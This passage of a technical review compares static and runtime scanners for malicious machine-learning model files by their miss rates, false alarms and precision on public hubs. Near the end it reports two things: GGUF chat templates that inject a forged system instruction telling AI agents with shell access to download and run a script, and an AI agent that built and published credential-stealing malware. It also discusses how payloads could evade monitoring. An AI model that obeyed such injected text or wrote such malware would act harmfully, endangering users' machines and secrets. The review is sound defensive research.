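Evasion samples can also stop working as attacks. The Keras developers closed one of the reported loading routes in version 3.9.0. NVIDIA closed another in its NeMo toolkit but postponed fixing a third, saying it could not do so without making the software unusable. If a framework version no longer loads a sample, a scanner's failure to flag it doesn't put users of that version at risk. Researchers who reuse an old set should check that each sample still runs and report when its technique became public.

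A test set that developers have already seen mainly shows whether they have added the published cases to their scanners. To find out whether a scanner can handle unfamiliar attacks, researchers need variants that its developers haven't seen. New variants can bias the results against scanners, however, because researchers often design them to evade the rules that scanners use. When Liu and colleagues generated attacks automatically, their software rejected any that directly called a function on a short list of well-known dangerous ones, so denylist scanners were bound to do badly on the rest.

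### From variants to the files users meet

A scanner's false negative rate in practice depends on how often attackers use each technique:

FNR = Σₖ *w*ₖ*m*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is the share of malicious files that use technique *k*, and *m*ₖ is the share of those files that the scanner misses. The *w*ₖ add up to 1, with "no disguise" counted as a technique. An evasion test gives information about *m*ₖ but not *w*ₖ.

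*ShadowPickle* reports that PickleScan caught 84 of 85 malicious files that the MalHug search had found on Hugging Face, a miss rate of 1.2%. It caught only 7 of 57 evasive files built from the callables of Liu and colleagues, a miss rate of 88%. PickleScan's overall miss rate therefore depends heavily on the share of malicious files that are evasive. If 5% were like the evasive set and the rest like MalHug's, it would miss 5.5% of all malicious files. If half were evasive, it would miss 44%.

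Nobody knows the true share, which is the main reason not to treat an evasion rate as a field rate. Getting past a scanner is also only part of an attack. *ShadowPickle*'s hardest attack works only if the victim first installs a tampered software package. Its other two attacks require the victim to turn off PyTorch's weights-only protection and to obtain extra code. Of the 133 callables Liu and colleagues found, only 68 can run arbitrary code. Most of the others read or write files, and four are helpers that do no damage alone.

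Attackers can at any time change the share of malicious files that are built to evade scanners. Collections of known malware probably understate this share, because researchers often use scanners to find the files. Techniques from research papers also appear on model hubs. Ali and Case, for example, found a malicious model on Hugging Face that used one of the packaging methods Liu and colleagues had described.

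Even the evasion score may overstate how well a scanner protects an organisation that expects a skilled attacker. An attacker who can test files in advance will use a variant that gets past the scanner. ModelAudit caught 19 of the 29 variants, more than any other static scanner, but an attacker who knew the results could choose one of the other ten.

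## Running the models to check the verdicts

Runtime tools load the model in isolation from any real user's data and monitor what happens. A disguised payload still has to do something once the victim loads the file, and these tools can observe it without recognising the names of callables or finding the pickle inside an archive. Most of the tricks that defeat static scanners therefore don't work against them.

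These tools record system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or uses the network. A payload that steals a password file has to make such calls whichever Python function it uses. But loading even a harmless PyTorch model can produce thousands of them, most from PyTorch and Python rather than from the file, so each tool needs a rule for picking out the suspicious ones.

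### Four rules for judging system calls

ModelTracer, from Casey and colleagues' search of Hugging Face, has the simplest rule. It raises an alarm if it detects any of four system calls, which start programs, use the network or change a file's permissions. It doesn't check whether the model or some other software made the call.

DynaHug learns how harmless models behave instead of using a list. To build it, Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, took about 2,000 of the most-liked Hugging Face models for one task, such as text generation, loaded each in a container and counted how often each system call occurred. They then trained a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary around examples of a single kind, on the counts from harmless models. DynaHug labels any model outside the boundary malicious.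 They trained a separate classifier for each task because they expect models for the same task to behave alike.

ModelShield, which Ali and Case built, first tries to establish that the model caused a system call. It identifies the file's format from its metadata, extension and first few bytes, then generates a suitable input, such as a random image for a vision model, so that it can run the model as well as load it. Wrappers around the frameworks' loading and prediction functions give each operation an ID number and record which thread (a single sequence of instructions) is carrying it out. When a thread makes a system call, a monitor in the Linux kernel looks up the ID number of the thread's current operation and attaches it to the call. If the thread starts another process, the monitor copies the number to that process, so ModelShield can trace a command shell back to the model that launched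 it.

ModelShield then compares the calls with 195 attack patterns in eight classes, including data theft, remote control and ransomware. Many patterns are sequences of calls. One pattern for stealing login keys matches only if the model opens a private key file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends roughly as much data over that connection as it read, allowing for encoding. Without such conditions, ModelShield could raise a false alarm when a model reads a system file to look up a network address and then downloads its weights.

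RE-MOAT instead lists what models are allowed to do. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) compiled a separate list for each framework and phase, such as loading or prediction. A PyTorch model that is loading may read Python's files and its own folder, write to certain temporary locations and print text, but may not open a network connection. They based the lists on 600 harmless models they generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face. The longest list has only 21 entries, because models that use the same framework make similar requests.

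### Results on PickleBall's files

Ali and Case ran ModelShield and DynaHug on PickleBall's 252 benign and 84 malicious files, and Kellas and colleagues ran ModelTracer on the same files. The RE-MOAT paper relabels some of them, so its results come later.

| Tool | TP | FN | FP | TN | FPR | FNR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 47 | 37 | 0 | 252 | 0% | 44.0% | 0.72 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 40 | 0 | 252 | 0% | 47.6% | 0.69 |
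| DynaHug | 84 | 0 | 252 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.40 |

An alarm from ModelShield is strong evidence that something is wrong with the file. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 benign files, so the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is about 1.2% if the files are independent. The static scanner ModelAudit flagged 91 of the same files.

A clean result is weaker evidence, because 37 of the 289 files that ModelShield passed (13%) are labeled "malicious" in the collection. Someone who used ModelShield to check a static scanner's alarms would correctly dismiss every false alarm, but would also dismiss many alarms on files labeled malicious.

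In a test by Nambiar and colleagues, ModelTracer caught 1,760 of 2,025 malicious models (87%), compared with 52% of PickleBall's malicious files, and again raised no false alarms. The group made all but 25 of the malicious models by planting payloads in ordinary ones. Half of the planted payloads came from public collections of attack code and did things like opening a remote shell, which is what ModelTracer looks for. Many of PickleBall's malicious files do much less.

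Running a model takes longer than reading its file. ModelShield's median time was 12.3 seconds per model in Ali and Case's large scan, compared with 2.3 seconds for ModelScan and 0.07 seconds for PickleScan.

### Why DynaHug flagged everything

DynaHug's developers tested it on text-generation models, where it flagged one of 2,025 harmless models and caught 2,011 of 2,025 malicious ones. The test somewhat favored DynaHug, because the developers had used about half of the 25 real malicious models to choose the classifier's settings. Among models that turn text into numerical features, DynaHug caught only 13 of 17 real malicious ones but nearly all of those with planted payloads.

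Ali and Case ran the text-generation classifier on PickleBall's files, which come from 16 libraries for many different tasks. They attribute its failure to this mismatch. A checkpoint for text generation usually contains little besides weights, but a YOLO file makes Python import parts of the YOLO library, which opens more files and changes the counts. DynaHug can't distinguish an unfamiliar library from an attack because both put the counts outside its boundary.

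This explanation is convincing for YOLO models but less so for the 76 benign files from the sentence-transformers library, which DynaHug also flagged. PyTorch's weights-only unpickler accepted all 76, so they contain little besides weights and should load much like text-generation models. When Ali and Case tried DynaHug on other files, it gave all of them, including a harmless PyTorch model, the same confidence score.

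A difference in the test environment could have contributed. Nambiar and colleagues warn that the record of system calls varies with the software and hardware on which a model loads, so they used a fixed container. DynaHug also counts calls unrelated to the model. If Ali and Case's setup produced a different number of these background calls, every file could have fallen outside the boundary. Running a few harmless text-generation models in the same setup would show whether this happened.

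### The 37 files that ModelShield missed

Ali and Case examined each miss and found none in which ModelShield had recorded one of its attack patterns but failed to recognise it.

| What happened | Files |
|---|---|
| The file contains no payload and has the wrong label | 1 |
| The payload needs a package that was not installed | 5 |
| The payload needs Windows | 4 |
| The payload is broken or needs a missing file | 4 |
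| The payload only prints text | 16 |
| The payload writes a harmless file | 4 |
| The payload does something else that Ali and Case consider harmless | 3 |

Ali and Case found the mislabelled file, `twitter-roberta-base-sentiment.bin`, when they looked into ModelShield's misses. Qin and colleagues found the same error while checking labels for their own benchmark. They inspected the file by hand, ran it in a sandbox and concluded that it was benign.

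Digregorio and colleagues reached the same conclusion and found out why ModelTracer flags the file. Loading the file makes Python import `huggingface_hub`, a package for downloading models, and one of its dependencies briefly opens a socket. ModelTracer wrongly attributes that call to the model. RE-MOAT avoids this mistake by importing such packages before it starts recording.

One of ModelTracer's 44 correct detections was therefore probably an accident. With the label corrected, ModelTracer would have 43 correct detections and one false alarm. The same stray call may also explain the file's label, because Casey and colleagues' search with ModelTracer was one of the two main sources of PickleBall's malicious files.

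The nine files that needed another environment are real misses for some users. Five of them rely on packages such as `requests` or Pillow, which many people have installed, and ModelShield caught all five once Ali and Case installed the missing packages. The other four call Windows functions or try to start the Windows calculator, but the test machines ran Linux.

Four payloads failed before they did anything. One has a syntax error and another tries to print a variable that doesn't exist, so neither can do harm as written. The other two rely on files that didn't come with the models, `bad_dataloader.py` and `exec_test.py`, so their effect depends on what those files contain.

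Ali and Case judged that the other 23 ran without causing harm. Sixteen printed text and four wrote files with names like `p0wn3d.txt`. One prepared some code but never ran it, and one started Python's debugger, which stops the program until someone types a command. The last used `numpy.load` to rebuild an array from data in memory. It may also be mislabeled, but Kellas and colleagues found that `numpy.load` can also fetch a hidden payload.

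### Whether a file that only prints a message is malicious

Sixteen of the 84 files labeled malicious do nothing more harmful than display text on the screen, so ModelShield's miss rate depends heavily on whether such files count as malware.

One view is that files with harmless payloads still count as malicious, because they run code that has nothing to do with loading a model. Qin and colleagues give this definition to the language model in their scanner, DITTO. The nine attacks they built themselves only print "Yippie!". On this view, the message proves that the attacker can run code, and the next version of the file could do anything. Users also have no good reason to accept a model that runs code they didn't ask for, even if the current code is harmless.

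The opposing view is that a file is malicious only if it harms or tries to harm the computer. Digregorio and colleagues argue that printing has no effect on the system an attacker wants to compromise. They also argue that calling `eval` gives an attacker nothing new, because every pickle can already run Python code. On this view, a test that includes printed messages penalises a tool for ignoring harmless behaviour.

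The better definition depends partly on the tool. A scanner that checks only names gives the same verdict to a pickle that calls `eval` to print a greeting and one that calls `eval` to steal a password, so the greeting is a fair substitute for the theft when testing that scanner. It is a poor substitute when testing ModelShield, which would detect different system calls in the two cases and so could miss the greeting but still catch the theft.

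Someone deciding whether to load a file can reasonably reject it for containing uninvited code, but someone estimating how many people attack users through model hubs should leave out the greetings, because many of them are probably researchers' demonstrations.

The table shows ModelShield's recall under several definitions. The last column adds the five files ModelShield caught after Ali and Case installed the missing packages.

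| Files counted as malicious | Number | Recall as tested | Recall with packages installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files with that label | 84 | 56% | 62% |
| Without the mislabelled file | 83 | 57% | 63% |
| Also without the 23 harmless files | 60 | 78% | 87% |
| Also without the four failed payloads | 56 | 84% | 93% |

With the failed payloads left out and the packages installed, the only remaining misses are the four Windows files. But the third row depends on what Ali and Case consider harmless, while Digregorio and colleagues' list of harmless files doesn't include any that write to disk. If the four files that write to disk count as malicious, there are 64 malicious files and recall is 73% as tested, or 81% with the packages installed.

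ModelShield's patterns don't strictly follow the harm-based definition either. Ali and Case count starting any command shell as an attack, so a payload that uses a shell to print "hello" should raise an alarm, even though one that prints the same word directly from Python does not. They also added a pattern for a model that ran `touch`, which often only creates an empty file, but classed payloads that created text files from Python as harmless.

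### The same outputs scored under both definitions

Digregorio and colleagues scored six tools on PickleBall's files under both definitions. They removed three Windows files, which couldn't work on their Linux machines, and moved the mislabelled file to the benign group. That left 80 malicious and 254 benign files. One of the benign files is in PickleBall's repository but not in its published count.

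The second set of scores counts another 21 files as benign instead of malicious. Eighteen only print a message or do something similar. One has a syntax error, one prepares code without running it, and one tries to run a missing script. The F1 scores below are calculated from the published counts.

| Tool | FP / FN, original definition | F1 | FP / FN, harm-based definition | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
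| ModelScan | 16 / 7 | 0.86 | 35 / 5 | 0.73 |
| ModelTracer | 1 / 38 | 0.68 | 1 / 17 | 0.82 |
| Weights-only unpickler | 96 / 0 | 0.63 | 117 / 0 | 0.50 |
| Fickling | 96 / 0 | 0.63 | 117 / 0 | 0.50 |
| PickleBall | 52 / 0 | 0.75 | 73 / 0 | 0.62 |
| RE-MOAT | 0 / 21 | 0.85 | 0 / 0 | 1.00 |

ModelScan does slightly better than RE-MOAT under the original definition and much worse under the harm-based one, although neither tool's output changed. ModelScan had flagged 19 of the 21 files, and those alarms count as correct detections on the left of the table and as false alarms on the right. Both runtime tools do better under the harm-based definition, and all the other tools do worse.

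RE-MOAT's perfect score should be read with some caution, because the 21 files that the group relabelled are the same 21 that RE-MOAT missed. This overlap isn't surprising, since the group designed RE-MOAT to ignore actions like printing. The group published both sets of scores. It also installed every package the files needed, which Ali and Case did only after their main test. If the three Windows files count as misses, RE-MOAT caught 59 of 62 harmful files, or 95%.

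Digregorio and colleagues write that ModelTracer looks for Python's `exec` and `eval` as well as the four system calls. But it missed all 21 relabelled files, most of which call `eval`. In practice it seems to react only to the system calls, as Kellas and colleagues reported.

### A language model with its own standard

The choice of definition also affected DITTO, which simulates loading and has a language model judge the result. Qin and colleagues normally use DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge but also tried two others on their 1,051-file benchmark.

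| Judge | False alarms (959 benign files) | Misses (92 malicious files) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7 | 0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 3 | 24 | 0.83 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Qin and colleagues describe the 24 files that GPT-4.1-nano missed as obvious demonstrations of an attack, such as running a command that prints a message, rather than attempts to do damage. GPT-4.1-nano received the same evidence as the other two judges, so DITTO had found the suspicious operations, but GPT-4.1-nano didn't classify them as malicious.

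Qin and colleagues told the judge to treat every unnecessary action as malicious, so these are clear errors under their definition. If harmless demonstrations counted as benign, GPT-4.1-nano would go from the worst judge in the published comparison to the best, catching all 68 remaining malicious files with three false alarms, for an F1 of 0.98. DeepSeek would have 31 false alarms and an F1 of 0.81, and Gemini would have 24 false alarms and an F1 of 0.85.

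The written instructions alone did not make all three models apply the same standard, so anyone who replaces the language model in such a scanner should test the new one on harmless demonstrations as well as real attacks.

### What a test run can miss

A runtime tool can detect only what the payload does during the test. An attacker could write a payload that waits for a certain date, user name or input phrase. Ali and Case give each model one made-up input and stop after 300 seconds, so ModelShield would probably miss a payload that waits ten minutes.

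Some tools also stop monitoring too early. ModelTracer and DynaHug record only the loading phase, but some attacks run when the model makes its first prediction. ModelShield and RE-MOAT can monitor both loading and prediction. Digregorio and colleagues tested RE-MOAT on 31 demonstration attacks, including four TensorFlow attacks that act only during prediction, and it caught all of them. Their test on PickleBall's files would not have shown this ability, because a pickle payload normally runs while the file loads.

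The test machine also has to resemble the user's machine. ModelShield and RE-MOAT run on Linux, so they can miss payloads written for Windows or macOS. A payload may also fail before it does anything visible if it needs a package that the test machine lacks. Ali and Case kept five ready-made software environments because building a separate one for every model would have taken too much time and storage.

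A tool can reduce this risk by reporting an incomplete run as a failed scan instead of a clean result. Digregorio and colleagues did this in their large scan of Hugging Face by leaving out models with missing packages. Most of the 13 PickleBall files that needed another environment or had failed payloads should cause an error when they load. If ModelShield had reported those errors as failed scans, the files would have lowered its scanning coverage instead of adding to its misses.

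Malware can also check whether it is being monitored and, if so, hide its malicious behavior. RE-MOAT records system calls through `ptrace`, the Linux interface that debuggers use, and a program can detect this. Ali and Case chose a monitor inside the kernel because code in the model can't detect it, but a payload might still detect other signs of a test, such as a machine with no personal files. Digregorio and colleagues know of no public model that tries to evade runtime analysis. Attackers have had little reason to try, since PickleScan and ClamAV, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, never load the files.

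## What scanners flag on public hubs

Almost every file on a public hub is harmless, and almost none has a reliable label. Researchers can check the files that a scanner flagged to see how many of its alarms were right, but they can't check the hundreds of thousands that it passed. Hub scans are therefore good evidence of a scanner's precision but weak evidence of how much malware it misses.

### Early searches and JFrog's 96%

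MalHug's 2024 search of Hugging Face found 91 malicious models among 705,991. Its developers checked the suspicious function calls in pickle models and found that 98% were harmless uses of `getattr`. If a scanner had raised an alarm for every suspicious call, at least 98% of its alarms would have been false.

Casey and colleagues' search with ModelTracer had a similar problem. According to *ShadowPickle*, the search covered 12,793 models and found 14 malicious ones, and Ali and Case report that 84% of the models it flagged were false positives. If both figures describe the same search, ModelTracer flagged between 85 and 90 models, and its false positive rate was only about 0.6%. At that rate, we would expect one or two false alarms on PickleBall's 252 benign files, so it is unsurprising that ModelTracer raised none.

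The best-known figure comes from JFrog, which sells a competing scanner. In a post announcing that its scanner would run on Hugging Face, JFrog (2025) reported that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" by the hub's pickle scanning were false positives. JFrog says it analyzed all the models with that label, but the text of the post doesn't give their number or the method used to decide which were harmless. If JFrog used its own scanner to decide, the 96% is the share of those models on which the two scanners disagreed. The post also says that JFrog's scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives", which is a different claim.

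The 96% is the share of alarms that are false, or one minus the precision. It is not the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless models that get flagged. If a scanner flags 1,000 of a million models and 960 of those are harmless, 96% of its alarms are false but its false positive rate is about 0.1%.

JFrog's main example is a file that an unknown user uploaded as `THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl`. Hugging Face marked it "unsafe" because it contains the same harmless `getattr` call as YOLO11.

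The post also describes a model, `zpbrent/transfo-xl`, that the hub marked as safe although loading it makes Python download and load a second, malicious model, `zpbrent/reuse`. All five tools in the *ShadowPickle* tests caught the second model, so a scanner can detect a payload and still pass the file that fetches it.

JFrog is less consistent about the middle grade, "suspicious", which it counts against other scanners whether or not the model is harmless. It complains that more than 28,000 models on the hub had this label, including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month, and that users had learned to ignore it. But it also counts a model that starts the Windows calculator as a false negative because the hub had labeled it only "suspicious".

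### Hugging Face's own labels

Qin and colleagues checked a smaller, more recent group of alarms by hand. In their survey of popular recent repositories, Hugging Face had labeled 5,840 files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that use `getattr`. The most popular of the 21, published by boltzgen, had about 600,000 downloads a month.

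The result is compatible with JFrog's figure. If 96% of such alarms are false, there is a 42% chance that 21 alarms picked at random will all be false. The survey also covered only popular files, which are probably less likely to be malicious than the average flagged file.

If all 8,859 labeled files are harmless, the hub's false positive rates are the same as its alarm rates, 0.2% counting only "unsafe" labels and 34.1% counting "caution" labels too. Qin and colleagues don't report inspecting the "caution" files, but even if one in 100 of them were malicious, the higher rate would fall only to 33.9%.

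The false negative rate depends much more on what those files contain. If 30 of the "caution" files were malicious, a user who avoided only "unsafe" files would have been exposed to all 30, and the "unsafe" label would have steered them away only from harmless models. The survey can't rule this out, or show whether any of the 5,840 "safe" files were malicious.

The researchers ran PickleScan on the 685 pickle files for which the hub had no valid result, and inspected all of them. PickleScan flagged about 23%, and every flagged file was harmless. This figure is comparable to the 34.1% because both count unfamiliar imports as alarms. A user who rejects every file with an unfamiliar import can expect to reject roughly a quarter to a third of popular new pickle files.

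### Three thousand popular text-generation models

*ShadowPickle* reports a larger test of false alarms, which ran five tools on the 3,000 most-liked text-generation models on Hugging Face that came with a `pytorch_model.bin` file.

| Tool | Models flagged | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0% |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0% |
| ModelTracer | 0 | 0% |
| Weights-only unpickler | 54 | 1.8% |
| Fickling | 2,834 | 94.5% |

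PickleScan's zero means little, because the researchers had left out models that the hub's own PickleScan flagged. ModelScan had a similar advantage, because the hub also runs Guardian, the commercial scanner from ModelScan's maker, Protect AI. Models that matched Protect AI's rules had probably been removed before the test began.

False alarm rates also depend on the type of model. The weights-only unpickler refused 1.8% of these models but 37.7% of PickleBall's benign files, many of which were YOLO object detection models. Someone who downloads only popular language models would see few false alarms from any of these tools except Fickling, while someone who works with object detection would see many.

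Ohayon and colleagues reported that ModelScan flagged every benign file they scored, using commit abc4b15 of its source code. In *ShadowPickle*'s test, the same commit flagged none of the 3,000 benign models. It is therefore very unlikely that a fault makes this version flag everything. The earlier result probably came from how Ohayon and colleagues ran the tool or recorded its results.

Fickling rated all 2,834 flagged models "likely unsafe". It rated 142 others "likely safe" and crashed on the remaining 24. The 15 libraries that most often triggered its alarms were all on PyTorch's allowlist, so Fickling was mostly warning about imports that PyTorch's default loader accepts.

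The researchers then modified Fickling and ran it again on the same models. The modified version rated four of them "likely unsafe" and 2,370 "suspicious". Its false positive rate is therefore 0.1% or 79%, depending on whether "suspicious" counts as an alarm. The published counts for this version add up to 3,018 models instead of 3,000, but the difference is too small to affect this comparison.

### ModelShield's scan of new uploads

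Ali and Case looked at new uploads instead of popular models. They ran ModelShield, their runtime monitor, on 145,000 models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026. Of these, 105,000 came from Hugging Face, 30,000 from the Chinese hub ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, a data-science site that also hosts models. They confirmed 41 models as malicious, all on Hugging Face, and then ran four static scanners on them.

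| Scanner | Caught | Share of 41 | Reasons for the misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 29% | Functions missing from its denylist; compressed Joblib, Dill and old TAR files |
| PickleScan | 23 | 56% | The same |
| Fickling | 33 | 80% | Compressed Joblib files and archives |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 93% | Hung on three models |

The functions missing from the denylists include `smtplib.SMTP`, which connects to a mail server, and `timeit.timeit`, which runs code to time it. ModelAudit's three misses were all files it never finished scanning, not files it passed as safe, so it would get a perfect score in a study that left out failed scans.

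When Ali and Case checked, Hugging Face's scanners had flagged only six of the 41 models, plus some of the files in a seventh. PickleScan caught 23 on the researchers' machines, although the hub runs PickleScan too. Ali and Case don't explain the difference. The hub may have been using an older version, or the researchers may not have counted the hub's middle grade as a detection.

Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 files as real-world malware. Twenty-four have "bypass" in their names, such as `modelscan-bypass-timeit`, and many others are called "poc" (proof of concept) or "test". Four accounts uploaded 22 of the 41 files, and 35 files had no downloads when ModelShield found them.

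The attacker presented one of the two, `lqc_model`, as a version of the language model Qwen2. Such a model should need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes and held a single command that gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It was packed in PyTorch's old TAR format. None of the hub's scanners flagged it in the three days it was online, and people downloaded it 108 times. The other, `test-lora-weights`, collected account names, system details and environment variables, which often contain passwords, and sent them to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged that one, and nobody had downloaded it.

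ModelScan's 29% thus comes mostly from files made to get past scanners. Ten of the 41 names refer to a ModelScan bypass or a gap in its denylist. The uploaders presumably checked beforehand that ModelScan passed their files, so its low score is close to guaranteed.

ModelScan did far better on older malware from the same hub, catching 84 of 85 malicious files (99%) from MalHug's search in the *ShadowPickle* tests. That figure is probably too high because MalHug used ModelScan to select candidates, and 29% is probably too low for ordinary malware. The two rates differ mainly because of who uploaded the files and how the researchers found them.

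### Why the 41 models can't measure recall

ModelShield caught all 41 models, but it had to, because the list includes only models that ModelShield detected. If it had been half as good, it might have found 20 models and still scored 20 out of 20.

ModelShield initially missed one of the 41, `tabular-playground`, whose pickle ran a command. Ali and Case gave GPT-5.5, a language model, the system-call records of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed and asked it to look for unusual behavior. GPT-5.5 flagged `tabular-playground`. The researchers confirmed the finding and gave ModelShield a new pattern for it, and the model appears among the 41 as a ModelShield detection. GPT-5.5 also raised false alarms. For example, it called one model malicious with high confidence because Python had looked through its list of folders twice.

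To get a better idea of ModelShield's recall, Ali and Case ran all the static scanners on a subset of 10,000 models. Of these, 565 were flagged by at least one scanner. They inspected the 565 by hand and found eight malicious models, five of which ModelShield had caught. Two of the other three crashed the framework before the payload ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

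Five out of eight is 63%, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 91%. The test is fairer to ModelShield's rivals than the list of 41 because ModelShield wasn't used to choose the eight. The test still leaves out any malicious model that all the static scanners passed, and Ali and Case don't report whether ModelShield found any such models in the subset. They also don't explain how they chose the 10,000 models.

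The missing models also affect the static scanners' scores. Suppose ModelShield catches five of every eight malicious uploads. Its 41 finds would then come from a total of about 66, leaving 25 models out of the comparison. ModelScan's recall would be 18% (12/66) if it caught none of those 25 and 56% (37/66) if it caught all of them. The published 29% is the share of ModelShield's finds that ModelScan also flags.

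The subset gives a much clearer result on false alarms. Of the 565 flagged models, 557 were harmless, so a user who ran all the static scanners and investigated every flagged model would find nothing harmful 98.6% of the time. This is slightly worse than JFrog's 96%, although the 98.6% covers several scanners together and a different group of models. The combined false positive rate looks moderate by comparison, at 5.6% (557 of 9,992 harmless models).

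Ali and Case call the 41 models "confirmed", but they don't report how many of ModelShield's alarms on the hub were false. ModelShield raised no false alarms on PickleBall's 252 benign files, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 1.2%, which would mean about 1,700 false alarms over 145,000 models.

### Why a good scanner can still be wrong most of the time

A modest false positive rate can go with very poor precision because malware is so rare. If *b* is the base rate (the share of files that are malicious), *r* is the scanner's recall and *f* is its false positive rate, then

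precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The first term in the denominator is the share of all files that are correctly flagged, and the second is the share that are falsely flagged. When *b* is small, the second term is almost equal to *f*, regardless of recall.

DITTO had the best results of any scanner on its own benchmark, PickleBench, with a false positive rate of 0.7% and no missed malicious files. If it did equally well on the subset that Ali and Case checked, which contained eight known malicious models in 10,000, it would catch all eight and raise 0.007 × 9,992 ≈ 70 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be 8/78, or about 10%. PickleBench has 92 malicious and 959 benign files, so the same error rates produce about seven false alarms there and a precision of 92/99, or 93%.

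The next table extends the calculation to other base rates, assuming that the scanner catches all malware. The last row counts only what Ali and Case call real-world malware. They kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until August 19, 2026, scanned another 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones, two of them real-world malware. Including the spring scan, they found four cases of real-world malware among roughly 329,000 models.

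| Files scanned | Malicious share | Precision at 0.7% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR | Precision at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO's PickleBench | 1 in 11 | 93% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Ali and Case's subset | 1 in 1,250 | 10% | 44% | 89% |
| MalHug's scan | 1 in 7,800 | 1.8% | 11% | 56% |
| Real-world malware in ModelShield's scans | 1 in 82,000 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 11% |

These shares are minimums, because each comes from tools that miss some malware. But the true shares would have to be many times higher for most flags to be correct. If Ali and Case's subset contained 16 malicious models instead of eight, 19% of the models flagged at a false positive rate of 0.7% would be malicious.

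At least half of a scanner's alarms in that subset can be right only if its false positive rate is about 0.08% or lower. To show with 95% confidence that a scanner meets this standard, researchers would have to run it on about 3,700 independent harmless files without a false alarm. The largest labelled collection, DITTO's PickleBench, has only 959 harmless files, and even the 3,000 text-generation models would not be enough.

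Low precision causes more trouble for users who scan many models. With a false alarm rate of 0.7%, a small company that downloads 200 new models a year would get one or two false alarms a year and could easily investigate them. ModelShield's extended scan covered roughly 2,100 models a day, and at the same rate somebody would have to investigate about 15 false alarms every day. Most weeks would have no real-world malware. Staff who see hundreds of false alarms in a row are likely to start dismissing alerts without looking, and could then dismiss a real one.

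The rates may also differ on a hub. DITTO's benchmark contains many files chosen because they cause trouble for other scanners, and few of the plain weight files that make up much of what people upload. DITTO might raise fewer false alarms on an ordinary mix of models, which would put its precision above 10%. Running it on a random sample of recent uploads and inspecting every alarm would settle this, but nobody has published such a test.

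### Harmful code that is not in a pickle

All these figures leave out attacks that don't use pickle. Two reports from November 2026 describe such attacks on Hugging Face. Catching or missing them would not change a scanner's score on any of the pickle collections.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models in GGUF, the usual format for sharing language models that people run on their own computers. Two attackers were responsible for the five models, which had 2,428 downloads in total. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and Düzgün notes that the number of people affected may be lower.

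The attacks use the chat template, a small program in the GGUF file that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The template can't reach the operating system, but it can add text that the user never sees. One attacker's template checks each message for a certain phrase. When a user types that phrase, the template adds a forged system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

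The other attacker, known as Mir2k, hid a Windows remote-control program after the weights in two GGUF files. Programs that load GGUF files read only the sections listed at the start of the file, so they ignore the extra data and the model works normally. On November 26, Mir2k changed the templates so the model would begin every answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracts the hidden program from the model file and starts it.

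A pickle scanner has nothing to read in such a file. A runtime monitor would have trouble too, even if it supported the format, because the hidden program starts only when a person copies the command and runs it. The attacker also rewrote the templates after the program was already in the files, so a scanner that checked only the templates at upload would have found nothing wrong.

Düzgün found the five models while presenting `gguf-radar`, a tool for detecting the same tricks. As with ModelShield's list, the count can't show how many malicious files the tool missed. The five models had far more downloads than the 41 from ModelShield's spring scan, which had 424 in total when ModelShield found them, partly because ModelShield caught some of its models within hours of upload. Even so, a count of malicious files gives a demonstration that nobody downloaded the same weight as a trojan that hundreds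 of people downloaded.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes the second report, which comes from JFrog's security researchers. On November 24, an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and access keys. The repository's settings file, `config.json`, pointed to Python files the agent had written. Loading the model with `trust_remote_code=True`, which lets a repository run its own code, would run the theft program before Python read any weights. The agent had also put the same program in two pickle files.

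Five hours later, the same account published a second model, `mistral-7b-utterance`, with the harmful Python code but no weights. It had no pickle to scan, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and the researchers found no sign of a victim. The agent had tested the first model on its own computer, which is the only one known to have leaked secrets.

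Suppose a pickle scanner had flagged both pickle files in the first repository. A study that counts files would record two detections and no misses, a false negative rate of 0%. A study that counts repositories would record one detection and one miss, a rate of 50%.
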